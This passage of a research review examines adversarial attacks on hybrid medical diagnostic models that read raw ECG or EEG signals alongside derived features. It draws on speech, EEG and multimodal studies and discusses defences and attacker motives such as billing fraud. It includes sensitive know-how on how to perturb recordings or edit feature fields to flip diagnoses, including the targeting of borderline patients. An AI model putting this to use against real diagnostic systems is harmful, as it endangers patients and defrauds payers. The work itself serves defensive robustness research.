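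With a budget of 0.01 millivolts, the attacker can shift the raw branch by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5. That is more than 3, so the raw branch would fail on its own. The ST level can move by only 0.01 millivolts, which shifts the derived branch by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. Together the two shifts come to at most 5.2, and the hybrid still gives the right diagnosis. (The shift is 5.0 if the two branches respond in opposite directions to the 20 samples they share.)

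Now suppose the derived branch favours the right diagnosis by only 1. The attacker has to overcome a total of 4, and the same 5.2 is enough. The feature is as hard to move as before, but it no longer contributes enough to make up for the raw branch.

Dividing each margin by the largest shift per millivolt gives the budget at which the diagnosis changes:

| Model | Margin | Largest shift per mV | Budget needed |
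|---|---|---|---|
| Raw branch alone | 3 | 500 | 0.006 mV |
| Derived branch alone | 3 | 20 | 0.15 mV |
| Hybrid, derived margin 3 | 6 | 520 | 0.0115 mV |
| Hybrid, derived margin 1 | 4 | 520 | 0.0077 mV |

Fooling the first hybrid takes almost twice the change that fools the raw branch, so Han and colleagues' idea works here. But that is still only one-thirteenth of the change needed to fool the derived branch alone. A change of 0.2 millivolts can fool even the derived branch, because it can shift that branch by 4, which exceeds its margin of 3. The same change can shift the raw branch by 100.

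Adding features can also make some patients' cases easier to attack. If the derived branch favours the wrong diagnosis by 1, the total margin falls to 2 and the hybrid fails at about 0.004 millivolts, a smaller perturbation than the raw branch alone would withstand. Ji and colleagues found such patients, people with acute coronary syndrome whom only their neural network detected and whose handcrafted features favoured the wrong diagnosis.

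A real hybrid could be much harder to fool than the one in the example, where the raw branch can shift the total without limit. In Ji and colleagues' best design, each branch passes on a probability between 0 and 1, so fooling the neural network completely can change the final score by no more than a fixed amount set by the learned weights. If the forest's contribution is larger than that amount, the attacker has to change the forest's output as well.

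### Finding the right change

The white-box attacks FGSM and PGD need to know how each voltage affects the model's loss. In a hybrid, a voltage acts both directly and through the features, and the gradient adds the two effects:

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + J_g(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}, \qquad z = g(x)$$

The matrix $J_g$ lists how much a small change in each voltage changes each feature. If the feature computation is differentiable, meaning its output changes smoothly with its input, standard software can calculate this matrix and the attack runs as usual.

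In an early demonstration from speech recognition, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a system that converts the sound wave into frequency features before a neural network reads them. They calculated the gradient through the feature step back to the sound wave. They tried to make the system transcribe each of 100 recordings as ten different wrong sentences, and succeeded every time. The peak amplitude of the added sound was typically about 3% of the recording's.

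Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, did the same to a system closer to medicine, which lets severely disabled people spell by looking at letters on a screen while electrodes record their brain activity. The software filters the signals, computes how the channels vary together, converts the result into a list of features and applies a simple classifier, with no deep network. Every step is differentiable, so the researchers rewrote them all in a machine-learning library and calculated gradients from end to end. Adding a small fixed pattern to the recordings made the system spell a letter of their choice more than 90% of the time on average, while random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The attack required recordings from the same user and the exact timing of the flashes on the screen.

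Many ECG features are less convenient for an attacker. To measure a QRS duration, software has to decide where the complex starts and ends, usually with thresholds, so a tiny change in voltage has either no effect or a sudden one. Random forests respond to small input changes in the same way.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the standard way to attack a model that includes a step that has no usable gradient. Attackers run the real step to get the model's output, but replace it with a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient. The gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack takes more iterations. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven depended on gradients being hard to obtain. With this and related methods, they broke six of the seven completely and the other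 partly.

The simplest approximation is to treat the awkward step as if it did nothing. This works for a step that cleans up an image, since the output looks much like the input, but it wouldn't work for a QRS duration, which is a single number. An attacker would instead have to write a smooth version of the measurement, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends to people who test defences, or perhaps train a small network to predict the duration from the trace.

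An attacker who doesn't know how the features are computed can submit altered recordings and see how the output changes. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) attacks DeepSpeech this way, combining a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful of many random alterations, with a method that estimates the gradient from changes in the output. This approach is much less powerful than using the real gradient. According to *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018), it could produce phrases of at most two words. For a standard ECG, measuring the effect of each voltage separately would take 60,000 submissions for a single step of the attack.

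An attacker can often ignore features that are hard to differentiate. In the worked example, an attack that uses only the raw branch's gradient needs a budget of at most 0.0125 millivolts, while the best possible attack on the hybrid needs about 0.0115 millivolts. Making the features hard to differentiate therefore adds almost no protection when the model also has a sensitive raw branch.

### From features back to a believable tracing

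Instead of starting from the voltages, the attacker could start from the features, work out which values would change the diagnosis, and then look for a tracing that has those values. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the second step the inverse feature-mapping problem. It is especially hard in the case they study, Android malware detection, because the detector reads a list of features, such as the permissions an app requests, but the attacker has to produce an app that runs.

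Many ECG tracings share the same QRS duration, while some combinations of features are impossible, such as an average R-R interval of 790 milliseconds with a heart rate of 120. Gong and Poellabauer also point out that a small change in a feature may need a large change in the recording, and vice versa, so the attack that changes the features least can require a large change to the signal.

Changing one feature usually changes others. To raise the ST level without leaving a visible step, an attacker has to blend the change into the end of the QRS complex and the start of the T wave. Software may then measure a longer QRS complex or a taller T wave. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features. They don't follow the gradient, so they may help or hinder the attack. A forest with 417 features can have many side effects of both kinds.

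Pierazzi and colleagues also list four constraints that a real attack has to meet. Each has an equivalent for ECGs:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker is able to make. Someone who edits a stored file can set every voltage separately. Someone who injects an electrical signal during the recording can only add to what the heart produces, without knowing exactly when each beat will come.
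- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does what it did before. Malware has to remain harmful. An altered ECG has to keep its correct diagnosis, which a cardiologist can check.
- Plausibility means that the result looks real to someone who inspects it. An ECG must not contain square waves, and its leads must also fit together, because lead III equals lead II minus lead I. An attack that moves leads I and III up by 0.01 millivolts and lead II down by 0.01 breaks this rule by 0.03 millivolts.
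- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever the software does to the recording before the model reads it, such as filtering.

Preprocessing can restrict an attacker considerably. The neural network in Ji and colleagues' hybrid reads one median beat, so changes that differ from one beat to the next mostly disappear. An attacker has to make the same change at the same point in every beat. At 76 beats a minute, this leaves about 4,700 voltages to choose freely instead of 60,000. It doesn't stop the attack, because a change repeated in every beat also appears in the median.

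Attackers can also include the preprocessing in their calculation. Yakura and Sakuma did this for speech by simulating filters, echoes and background noise while computing the change to the music. When they played the altered music through a loudspeaker and over the radio, DeepSpeech recognised the hidden phrase every time for all six combinations of music and phrase. This required a much larger change. In the hardest case, the added sound was about as powerful as the music, although none of the listeners heard the phrase.

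Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can succeed only if some permitted change to the features would fool the model. They also prove that, if such a change exists, the attack is certain to succeed when the attacker can give every feature any permitted value. People who edit an ECG file come close to this control over the raw voltages, but not over intervals and amplitudes, which depend on one another. When an attacker fully controls only some inputs, Pierazzi and colleagues recommend searching among those. For a hybrid, that means attacking mainly through the raw branch.

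Pierazzi and colleagues overcame the inverse problem for Android malware by copying working pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. The altered apps fooled both a leading detector and a version built to resist attack, and each took a few minutes on average to create. An ECG is probably easier to alter than an app, since an ECG with a slightly wrong voltage is still usable.

### Which features move easily

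The R-R interval, which Han and colleagues named first, is the best case for their argument. A QRS spike is often about a millivolt tall. A change of 0.01 millivolts might move its highest point by a sample or two, which is 2 to 4 milliseconds in an interval of roughly 790. Rhythm features are therefore very stable most of the time, but they can fail suddenly. If the spikes are small and one is close to the software's detection threshold, a slight change may make the software miss that beat. Two intervals of 790 milliseconds then become one of 1,580, and a regular heartbeat looks irregular.

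Amplitude features shift gradually as the limit on changes to the signal rises. Software usually measures the ST level against the baseline, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.01 millivolts can raise one and lower the other, moving the result by up to 0.02 millivolts. That is well below the 0.1 millivolts that doctors look for in most leads. With a limit ten or twenty times larger, though, the feature does little to hinder an attack, as Jia and Liao showed when they forged raised ST levels. The P wave, Han and colleagues' other example, is often only 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts tall, so the same small change affects its shape more than a QRS spike's.

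How much a small voltage change alters a measured duration depends on how steeply the trace crosses the point that the software marks. The T wave often returns to the baseline gradually. If the voltage falls by 0.001 millivolts per millisecond near the end of the wave, a change of 0.01 millivolts could move the mark by about 10 milliseconds. At 76 beats a minute, this would change the corrected QT interval by about 11 milliseconds.

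A spectrogram is a detailed feature. The one in Laranjeira and colleagues' detector has 25,600 values, so small changes can add up across it much as they do across the raw trace. Even a feature that summarises a long recording in a few numbers can be easy to change if the attack matches what the feature measures. Zhang and colleagues attacked a second spelling system, in which each letter flickers at its own frequency and the software detects that frequency in the brain signals. They added a faint wave that resembled the flicker of the letter they wanted. People couldn't see it in the recordings, but for six of the eight users it produced the chosen letter 70% to 100% of the time.

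The derived features that best resist small changes are often the ones doctors use. To shift them enough to change the model's output, an attacker has to alter the tracing in a way that a cardiologist would also read differently, so the adversarial example becomes a forged record. Forcing attackers to make larger changes may be the most useful thing derived features do, because larger changes are easier to notice, but someone has to look at the tracing to notice them.

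### When the branches disagree

Instead of adding the scores, a developer could require both branches to agree and send every disagreement to a doctor. In the worked example with equal margins, a change of 0.01 millivolts makes the raw branch wrong but not the derived one, so the patient gets a referral instead of a wrong diagnosis. The attacker needs a change of 0.15 millivolts to cause a wrong diagnosis, compared with 0.0115 millivolts when the model adds the scores.

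But a change of only 0.006 millivolts is enough to cause a referral, so the agreement rule makes the attack easier for someone who wants to delay a patient's treatment or flood a department with unnecessary reviews. Agreement also proves little when both branches read the same recording. In *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, Kassis and Hengartner (2021) fooled a speaker-recognition system and a fake-speech detector with the same audio in up to 94% of attempts, without access to either system's parameters.

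Under arrangement B, an attacker who alters only the stored signal leaves the separately sent features unchanged. This adds little protection in the worked example. The derived branch contributes a fixed 3, and the attacker overcomes the total of 6 through the raw branch with 0.012 millivolts instead of 0.0115. The main advantage of arrangement B is that the altered signal no longer matches the features, which helps only if something checks for the mismatch.

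Arrangement B also lets an attacker edit the ST field directly. Changing it by 0.3 millivolts would reverse the diagnosis in the example without touching the tracing, and the attacker wouldn't need a gradient to do it. Someone who can edit both could change the field by 0.1 millivolts and the signal by only 0.008. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about speech systems, in which a phone may compute the features and a remote server may classify them, so someone could insert a change at each step.

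Their experiments also show how a defender can detect an edit to the features alone. The full spectrogram of a real sound contains each value twice, in a mirrored pattern. Attacks that directly edited the spectrogram broke this pattern, and one line of code detected all of them. Attacks on the sound wave kept the pattern because the software computed the spectrogram afterwards. An attacker who knows about the check can get past it, but needs to make a larger change.

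Only arrangement C, in which the second input is an independent measurement, adds evidence about the patient that isn't already in the signal. If someone forges a perfect heart-attack tracing, the ST level, intervals and spectrogram derived from it under arrangement A will match, but an independent measurement such as the patient's troponin test will stay normal.

But independence doesn't help much if the model adds the scores. If a troponin result favours the right diagnosis by 3, the attacker still needs a change of only 0.012 millivolts, as under arrangement B. If the model requires agreement, changing the tracing alone can't produce a wrong diagnosis, although it can still cause a referral. Genuine disagreements would also cause referrals. Troponin takes hours to rise after an artery closes, so a patient in the first hour of a real heart attack can have the same abnormal ECG and normal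 blood test as a patient whose ECG was forged.

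## What have tests on models with several inputs found?

No one seems to have tested Han and colleagues' proposal directly on a medical model, whether for ECGs, brain recordings, sleep studies or scans combined with radiomics (measurements of shape, brightness and texture that software takes from an image). In a direct test, researchers would train three versions of one diagnostic model on the same patients, one given the raw signal, one its derived features and one both. They would then attack all three within the same perturbation budget, using full knowledge of how the software computes the features. A clinical journal may have published such a test, but for now the lack of one is the main gap in the evidence. The closest substitutes are tests on brain recordings, audio, video and groups of ECG networks, and their relevance to a hybrid ECG model varies widely.

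*Data synthesis and adversarial networks*, a review of cancer imaging, already suggested in 2021 that future studies consider attacks on the image features behind radiomics. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* addressed a small part of this. Its model read only images, but the researchers also took radiomic measurements. They found that the model's weakness was mainly associated with certain texture features, which describe how the brightness of nearby pixels is related, and not with overall brightness statistics. That fits the argument that an average is hard to change, but it doesn't show that a model would resist attacks if it also read the stable measurements.

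Recent tests still mostly use one input. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) audited four epileptic seizure detectors, all of which read only an EEG. A one-step white-box attack that changed the signal by 5% to 10% of its usual variation lowered the F1 score by up to 0.57. The attack altered the signal after each detector had filtered and rescaled it. Using the same procedure on a hybrid would change the input to the signal branch but not the features. Under arrangement A, nobody can do that by editing the recording, so a fair test has to change the recording and let the software recompute everything.

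### A brain-recording model that reads the signal and its spectrum

At least one attacked medical model is a hybrid, although the researchers who attacked it were studying something else. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *CBraMod*, describe a public EEG encoder trained on more than 9,000 hours of recordings. It cuts each channel into one-second pieces of 200 voltages and processes every piece twice. One branch passes learned filters over the voltages. The other computes the energy at each frequency and feeds those energies through a single layer. The encoder then adds the two results:

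$$e = e^{t} + e^{f}$$

Here $e^{t}$ comes from the voltages and $e^{f}$ from the frequencies. Both start from the same second of EEG, so this is arrangement A.

*SW-ProxyCE* attacked private models built on CBraMod and on two encoders that take only voltages as input, LaBraM and Neuro-GPT. The attacker had the public encoder and 20 labelled examples of each class, and took one FGSM step of a tenth of the signal's standard deviation. The attacker computed the gradient through the whole encoder, which in CBraMod includes the frequency branch.

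The table gives the results for seizure detection when the models were trained and tested on the same patients. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on seizures and the accuracy on other recordings, so guessing scores 50%.

| Encoder | Only a final layer trained | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| LaBraM (voltages) | 70.1% → 50.5% | 64.0% → 60.6% |
| Neuro-GPT (voltages) | 70.5% → 39.8% | 85.5% → 63.4% |
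| CBraMod (voltages and frequencies) | 70.5% → 54.9% | 81.8% → 77.4% |

The attack reduced CBraMod's performance, while random noise of similar size barely affected it. When only a final layer was trained, the attack left the hybrid model performing close to chance, though it still lost less performance than the other two models. After retraining, the hybrid lost far less than Neuro-GPT.

These results don't establish that the frequency branch made the difference, and the pattern disappears in another task. When the models had to recognise which of four movements a person was imagining, the CBraMod version with only a final layer trained fell from 50.2% to 1.4%, slightly lower than LaBraM and well below Neuro-GPT. The three encoders also differ in design, training data and signal filtering. Testing what the frequency branch contributes would require removing it, retraining the model and repeating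 the attack. The attack was also fairly weak because the attacker had no access to the final model, so the 77.4% doesn't show how well the model would withstand a white-box attack.

Calculating the gradient through the feature step, as Carlini and Wagner did for speech, also works on EEG spectrograms. *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) used this approach against a network that reads only the spectrogram. The attack reduced accuracy on the same kind of four-movement task from 74% to 20%, while random noise reduced it to 72%.

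The same study tested adversarial examples made for neural networks on a traditional classifier that uses hand-designed features of the signal. The examples worked, but less well than on the networks. This is mildly encouraging for a design like Ji and colleagues', where an attack computed only on the neural network might not change the random forest's vote. But the study also notes that traditional classifiers may need attacks designed for them.

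### From a spectrogram to a waveform and back

Audio researchers have tested more carefully whether an attack that fools a model reading one representation also fools a model reading another. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, 2019) tested two networks on sorting 1,000 music clips into ten genres, one using spectrograms and the other using waveforms. The researchers altered the spectrograms to fool the first network, converted them back into audio and gave that audio to the second. The waveform network's accuracy fell from 78% to 28%.

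Turning a spectrogram back into sound requires the phase, the position of each wave in its cycle, which a spectrogram doesn't record. Koerich and colleagues reused the phase of the original clip. It is fair to assume an ECG attacker could do the same, because someone who holds the original recording also has its phase. The researchers had to estimate the phase for a second type of spectrogram, which merges the frequencies into 64 bands. Even unaltered clips were noisy when converted back to sound this way, so they didn't test the attack on that type. The small grey spectrogram in Laranjeira and colleagues' ECG detector would probably be just as hard to reverse, but an attacker who calculates gradients from the voltages doesn't need to reverse it.

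The 28% is less bad for hybrids than it looks. On average, the added sound had 10% to 19% of the music's amplitude, depending on the attack, and the four people who listened to pairs of clips heard a difference every time. Koerich and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same strength, but their results suggest that noise alone did some of the damage. The one-step attack was less effective against the spectrogram network, which scored 17%, compared with about 10% under the iterative attack. But it added more noise and hurt the waveform network more, leaving it at 28% instead of 33%.

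Applying this to arrangement A raises a second problem. Each column of the spectrogram covers a short window of sound, and neighbouring windows overlapped by half. Changing the columns freely usually makes them inconsistent with each other, so no sound has exactly that spectrogram. Software that recomputes the spectrogram from the altered sound will therefore produce a somewhat different one from the one that fooled the network. Koerich and colleagues don't report whether the recomputed spectrogram still fools it. A hybrid would read both the new sound and the recomputed spectrogram, and nobody checked that combination.

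Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection*, come closer to it. They tried to make computer-generated speech pass as real to detectors trained to tell the two apart. Every attack altered the sound itself, so the features always matched the altered recording, as they would under arrangement A. One detector read the waveform, and the others read a spectrogram or one of two compact summaries of the spectrum, LFCCs and MFCCs, which space their frequency bands differently.

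The table gives the percentage of altered recordings that also fooled each of the other networks, and the results of a joint attack on all four.

| Attack computed on | LFCC network | MFCC network | Spectrogram network | Waveform network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC network | – | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| MFCC network | 100% | – | 99% | 0% |
| Spectrogram network | 96% | 97% | – | 0% |
| Waveform network | 64% | 39% | 99% | – |
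| All four together | 100% | 100% | 100% | 61% |

In the speech study, attacks on the derived features never fooled the waveform network, the opposite of what Koerich and colleagues found in their music study. The two studies used different tasks and networks, but the speech study also reported much lower noise levels, which fits the suspicion that plain noise explains part of the drop in the music study.

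The bottom row matters most for hybrids. The joint attack adds up the losses of the $K$ networks and follows the gradient of the total:

$$J(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} J_k(x, y)$$

An attacker would do roughly this to a hybrid that fails only when every branch is wrong. If a system passed a recording only when all four networks classified it as genuine, the joint attack could succeed at most 61% of the time. With only the three networks that read derived features, that limit would be close to 100%. Using several inputs did help in this experiment, but the protection came from the raw signal and the derived features were the weak part, the reverse of what Han and colleagues hoped for.

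This is probably because the features are detailed. Even the compact summaries contain dozens of numbers for each short stretch of speech, and all three describe much the same spectrum. The result is a good reason to worry about hybrids that use spectrograms, but it provides little evidence about those that use features such as an R-R interval or a QRS duration.

Deng and colleagues also found that the waveform network's weaknesses were very specific. They tried the altered recordings on networks trained to read only the first 48,000 of the 64,600 samples. The joint attack still fooled the versions that read derived features at least 99% of the time, but it never fooled the waveform version. An attacker who has the exact model can allow for its input length, but one who has only a similar model may not know to do so.

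### Finding the input that disagrees

When the inputs come from different sources, a model could in principle ignore one that someone has altered, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested this on models with three inputs each. One model used the picture, motion and sound in kitchen videos to recognise what people were doing. It named the right verb, such as "cut" or "open", 59% of the time. A white-box attack on any one input reduced this to 0.2% or less, even with the other two intact.

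Their solution is an "odd-one-out" network. It compares the internal features $z_1, \dots, z_k$ that the model extracts from its $k$ inputs and produces $k+1$ probabilities: one for each input having been altered, and one for none of them. The model also has $k+1$ ways of combining the features. Each of the first $k$ leaves out one input, and the last uses everything. The output is a weighted sum:

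$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i(z)\, e_i(z)$$

Here $o_i$ is the probability that input $i$ is the odd one out and $e_i$ is the combination that leaves it out. If the network gives a 95% probability that the picture has been altered, the combination of motion and sound gets 95% of the weight. The researchers trained the network on examples in which they had attacked one input and labelled which one. They left the parts that extract the features unchanged, so the method needs much less computation than retraining a whole model on attacked data.

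The defence greatly improved performance under attack. The kitchen model named the right verb 46% to 49% of the time, depending on which input was attacked, compared with 21% to 36% for the best earlier method and 50% to 56% for models that never received the altered input. For detecting cars from a camera image and two depth maps, an attack on the camera image reduced a standard model's average precision from 93.5 to 14.3, while the defended model scored 85.1. The defence hardly changed accuracy on unaltered data in the kitchen task and lowered it slightly in the driving task.

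Yang and colleagues computed these adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the defence, but used only ten PGD steps. A longer attack might do more damage.

The odd-one-out network was right 94% to 98% of the time in the driving task and 67% to 89% of the time in the kitchen task. Yang and colleagues explain the difference by how much the inputs overlap. A camera image and a depth map show the same car, but you can't tell much from the sound of a kitchen about what the picture should look like. By that reasoning, a hybrid ECG model should be ideal for this network, because a tracing and its intervals overlap completely.

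The method assumes the attacker has changed only one input. Under arrangement A, all the inputs change together and still agree, so the method has no inconsistent input to detect.

Some of Yang and colleagues' own inputs have this problem. The motion input in the kitchen task is optical flow, which software computes from the video frames, and one of the two depth maps in the driving task comes from a pair of camera images. The researchers altered each input separately, but editing the video file would change both the picture and the flow. The sound would then be the only unaltered input, and it might be the one that looks odd. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several inputs to future work.

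The defence suits arrangement B better, provided that the attacker alters the stored tracing but can't edit the separately sent fields. Even then, a mismatch between only two inputs doesn't by itself show which is wrong, a problem Yang and colleagues avoided by always using three. If the tracing implies a QRS duration of 93 milliseconds and the field contains 150, the system can refer the case to a doctor, but it can't safely choose an input to ignore. Arrangement C fits the method best because its inputs are independent.

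### Several networks reading one ECG

The most relevant ECG evidence comes from an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers the software averages. In *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, Wiedeman and Wang tried to give the networks different weaknesses so that one small change would be less likely to fool them all. Their networks read filtered versions of a single tracing, so this is another case of arrangement A.

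They used two methods. Frequency partitioning splits the tracing with two filters, so that different networks read different frequencies. Decorrelation adds a penalty during training if one network's internal features can predict another's. The ensemble also reports how uncertain it is, using the formula

$$I = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(f_k(x)\big)$$

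where $f_k(x)$ is the set of probabilities from network $k$ and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose there are two networks and two diagnoses. If one network gives atrial fibrillation a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, the average is 50%, and $I$ is about 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. If both give it 90%, $I$ is zero. It is also zero if both give 90% to the same wrong diagnosis, so this score can only catch attacks that fool the networks unequally.

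Wiedeman and Wang attacked all the networks together, with full knowledge of their parameters. The table shows the results for Han and colleagues' smooth attack on the 2017 single-lead recordings. The last column is the percentage of wrong answers that the ensemble marked as uncertain, averaged over every possible cut-off.

| Ensemble | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 10$ | Accuracy, $\epsilon = 50$ | Wrong answers marked uncertain, $\epsilon = 50$ |
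|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 69% | 3% | 17% |
| Frequency partitioning | 87% | 64% | 3% | 26% |
| Decorrelation | 84% | 68% | 12% | 46% |
| Both methods | 86% | 67% | 4% | 67% |
| Trained on attacked tracings | 83% | 79% | 59% | 23% |

At $\epsilon = 10$, simply having several networks made the biggest difference. The ordinary ensemble's accuracy fell by 15 points, which means it lost roughly 18% of the tracings it had classified correctly, compared with 74% for Han and colleagues' single network. The comparison is loose because the networks and attack settings weren't identical, but the large gap is the best sign in the ECG literature that several models are harder to fool at once than one.

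The advantage disappeared when the attacker could make changes five times as large. Reading different frequencies didn't improve accuracy, and at $\epsilon = 10$ it slightly reduced it. Together, the two methods made the ensemble better at flagging its errors. It was still wrong almost every time, but it marked about two-thirds of its mistakes as uncertain.

The defenses worked less well on 12-lead ECGs, which give the attacker many more voltages to adjust. The smallest smooth attack reduced the ordinary ensemble's accuracy from 80% to 29%, and the accuracy of the ensemble with both methods fell to 24%. Under the two strongest attacks, both ensembles had zero accuracy. Training on attacked tracings helped more, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered 12-lead ECGs from 80% to 58%, which is too low for hospital use.

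Whether a better warning is enough depends on who reads it. Wiedeman and Wang simulated a clinic in which half the tracings were unaltered and the rest had small, medium or large changes. The simulation sent the most uncertain cases to doctors and assumed the doctors were always right. On the 12-lead recordings, the ensemble with both methods left considerably fewer wrong diagnoses than any other version. But PGD and the smooth attack are designed only to cause a wrong answer. An attacker who knew about the referral rule would also try to make the networks agree on that answer, and a hybrid with an agreement rule would have to withstand this kind of attack.

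### Can a check on one signal detect the change?

A defence that takes fewer resources is to check whether a heart could plausibly have produced the tracing. The 2026 preprint *Beyond Input Stability* tested such "physiological anchor" checks against attacks on a heartbeat classifier for wearable devices, using 87,906 beats from the public MIT-BIH database. The classifier, a random forest, detected 96.2% of the abnormal beats without an attack, 50.9% under FGSM, and 45.3% under an attack transferred from another model.

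A random forest has no gradient, so the FGSM figure must also depend on an approximation or a stand-in model. That would explain why the supposedly more direct attack did slightly less damage. It also means having no gradient gave the forest little protection. Random forests usually read handcrafted features, as in Ji and colleagues' hybrid, but they can also read voltages. The result would count against Han and colleagues' proposal only if this forest read handcrafted features. Either way, the classifier wasn't shown to be a hybrid.

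The checks did badly against attacks that smooth the signal's amplitude, scoring between 0.274 and 0.553 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. According to the preprint, this is because these attacks preserve the signal's overall statistics while changing the features that the classifier uses.

That explains a score near 0.5 better than a score of 0.274. A score that low means the check usually rated the attacked beats as more normal than the real ones, perhaps because smoothing removes the noise that real recordings contain. Reversing the check to flag beats that look too clean would raise the score to 0.726. But this would work only until the attacker put some noise back, and it would probably also flag real recordings made with a good electrode.

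*Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2019), an earlier EEG study, similarly found no significant difference between the average spectrograms of original and successfully altered recordings. Averages can hide oddities in single recordings, so this is weaker evidence than a detector failing to flag altered recordings. Still, a person checking the spectrogram would be unlikely to see signs of tampering.

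*Beyond Input Stability* concludes that a sound defence has to compare measurements from several sensors (arrangement C). Its experiments show only that these particular checks on one signal failed, and the preprint presents the defence with several sensors as an open research problem.

### Images with text

Medical vision-language models also take two inputs, an image and text. Neither is computed from the other, so an attacker may be able to change either or both.

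Attacks on text can do more damage than attacks on other inputs. Yang and colleagues also tested a model that uses video, sound and words to judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Replacing one word per sentence reduced its accuracy from 80% to 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Attacks on the video reduced it to 51%, and attacks on the sound to 57%. The researchers' defence raised accuracy under the text attack to 66%.

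*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* points out, though, that a log of the inputs can often reveal altered text, while a small change to an image may be mistaken for an effect of ordinary processing or compression. Its attack therefore changes only the image. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, only the ability to submit images and see the scores the model gives to possible next words.

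An attacker who altered both inputs could make a smaller change to each, as in the earlier example of editing an ECG and its ST field together. The image-only attack doesn't measure this advantage, but it shows that an attacker can succeed without changing the text, so the log contains no suspicious sentence.

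## Who would attack a diagnostic model, and what access would they need?

The most plausible attackers are people who already handle a patient's data and whose income depends on the model's answer. Dentists who send X-rays to insurers are the clearest current case, because some US insurers now use software to read those X-rays and approve claims. Strangers who want to hurt patients have less reason to attack the model, and they have simpler ways to cause harm.

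An experiment needs only a model and a file to edit. Outside the laboratory, an attack is realistic only if six conditions hold for the same person at the same time:

1. The attacker has a motive, such as money or a better place on a waiting list.
2. The attacker can change the input, whether that is the signal, the derived features or both.
3. The attacker knows enough about the model, from a copy, a similar public model or repeated queries.
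4. There is no easier way to the same end.
5. The alteration survives filtering, compression and other processing, and gets past anyone who reviews the data.
6. The model's output changes a treatment or a payment.

### Medical billing as a precedent

After his 2018 experiments on eye photographs, X-rays and skin images, Finlayson examined the motives for attacks. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued that American health care already rewards people for shaping what they send to an algorithm.

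Doctors and hospitals describe each visit to the insurer in billing codes, and insurers run automated fraud detectors over the claims. Providers choose what they enter in a claim, and their payment depends on the detector's output. Some providers "upcode", billing for a more expensive service related to the one they performed. Others exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted. The article calls medical fraud a $250 billion industry. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on health-care AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), mentions that US prosecutors charged 193 people, including 76 medical professionals, over fraud with actual losses of $1.6 billion.

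Not all of this shaping is dishonest. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to use the code for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably reject the combination. It recommended billing for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. A doctor can follow this advice without submitting a false code, although the claim will omit a diagnosis the patient has.

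These examples are good evidence of motive but say little about method. *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson's companion piece to the article, describes providers finding profitable codes by trial and error. He thinks it is reasonable to call this an adversarial attack already, though a technically boring one. He also notes that hospitals spend up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, and that some were investing in software to optimise it.

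The *Science* article then describes a hypothetical case in which the same incentives could lead to attacks on images. An insurer won't pay for a mole's removal until a melanoma classifier has assessed a photograph of it. Dishonest clinics first send photographs of other patients' moles. The insurer responds with audits or technical tests to make sure the picture shows the right patient. The clinics start adding imperceptible changes to the right patient's photograph only after the insurer introduces these checks.

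Its example for signals comes from drug trials. If a regulator accepts an algorithm's reading of a wearable sensor as evidence that a treatment works, the company running the trial could alter the recordings made after treatment. Some companies would do this for money, and others might do it to rescue a borderline result for a product they believed would save lives.

Borderline cases generally suit an attacker. Finlayson and colleagues point out that doctors often can't be sure whether a mole is benign, so a reviewer would struggle to prove that the model's answer was wrong. Borderline cases also need the smallest changes. In the earlier hybrid ECG example, an attacker needed 0.0115 millivolts to overcome a total margin of 6. For a patient whose margin is only 0.5, the same model fails at about 0.001 millivolts, so an attacker who can choose which patients to target doesn't need a method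 that works on most of them.

### The missing condition in 2019

Finlayson wrote in the FAQ that adversarial attacks were "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, and listed problems such as biased models and new patient populations ahead of them. He thought people were unlikely to use the attacks to hurt patients. He noted that hackers had been able to attack pacemakers for more than a decade, but few seemed motivated to do so.

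He also thought that attacks on medical images were not very realistic yet, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used computer vision to approve anything.

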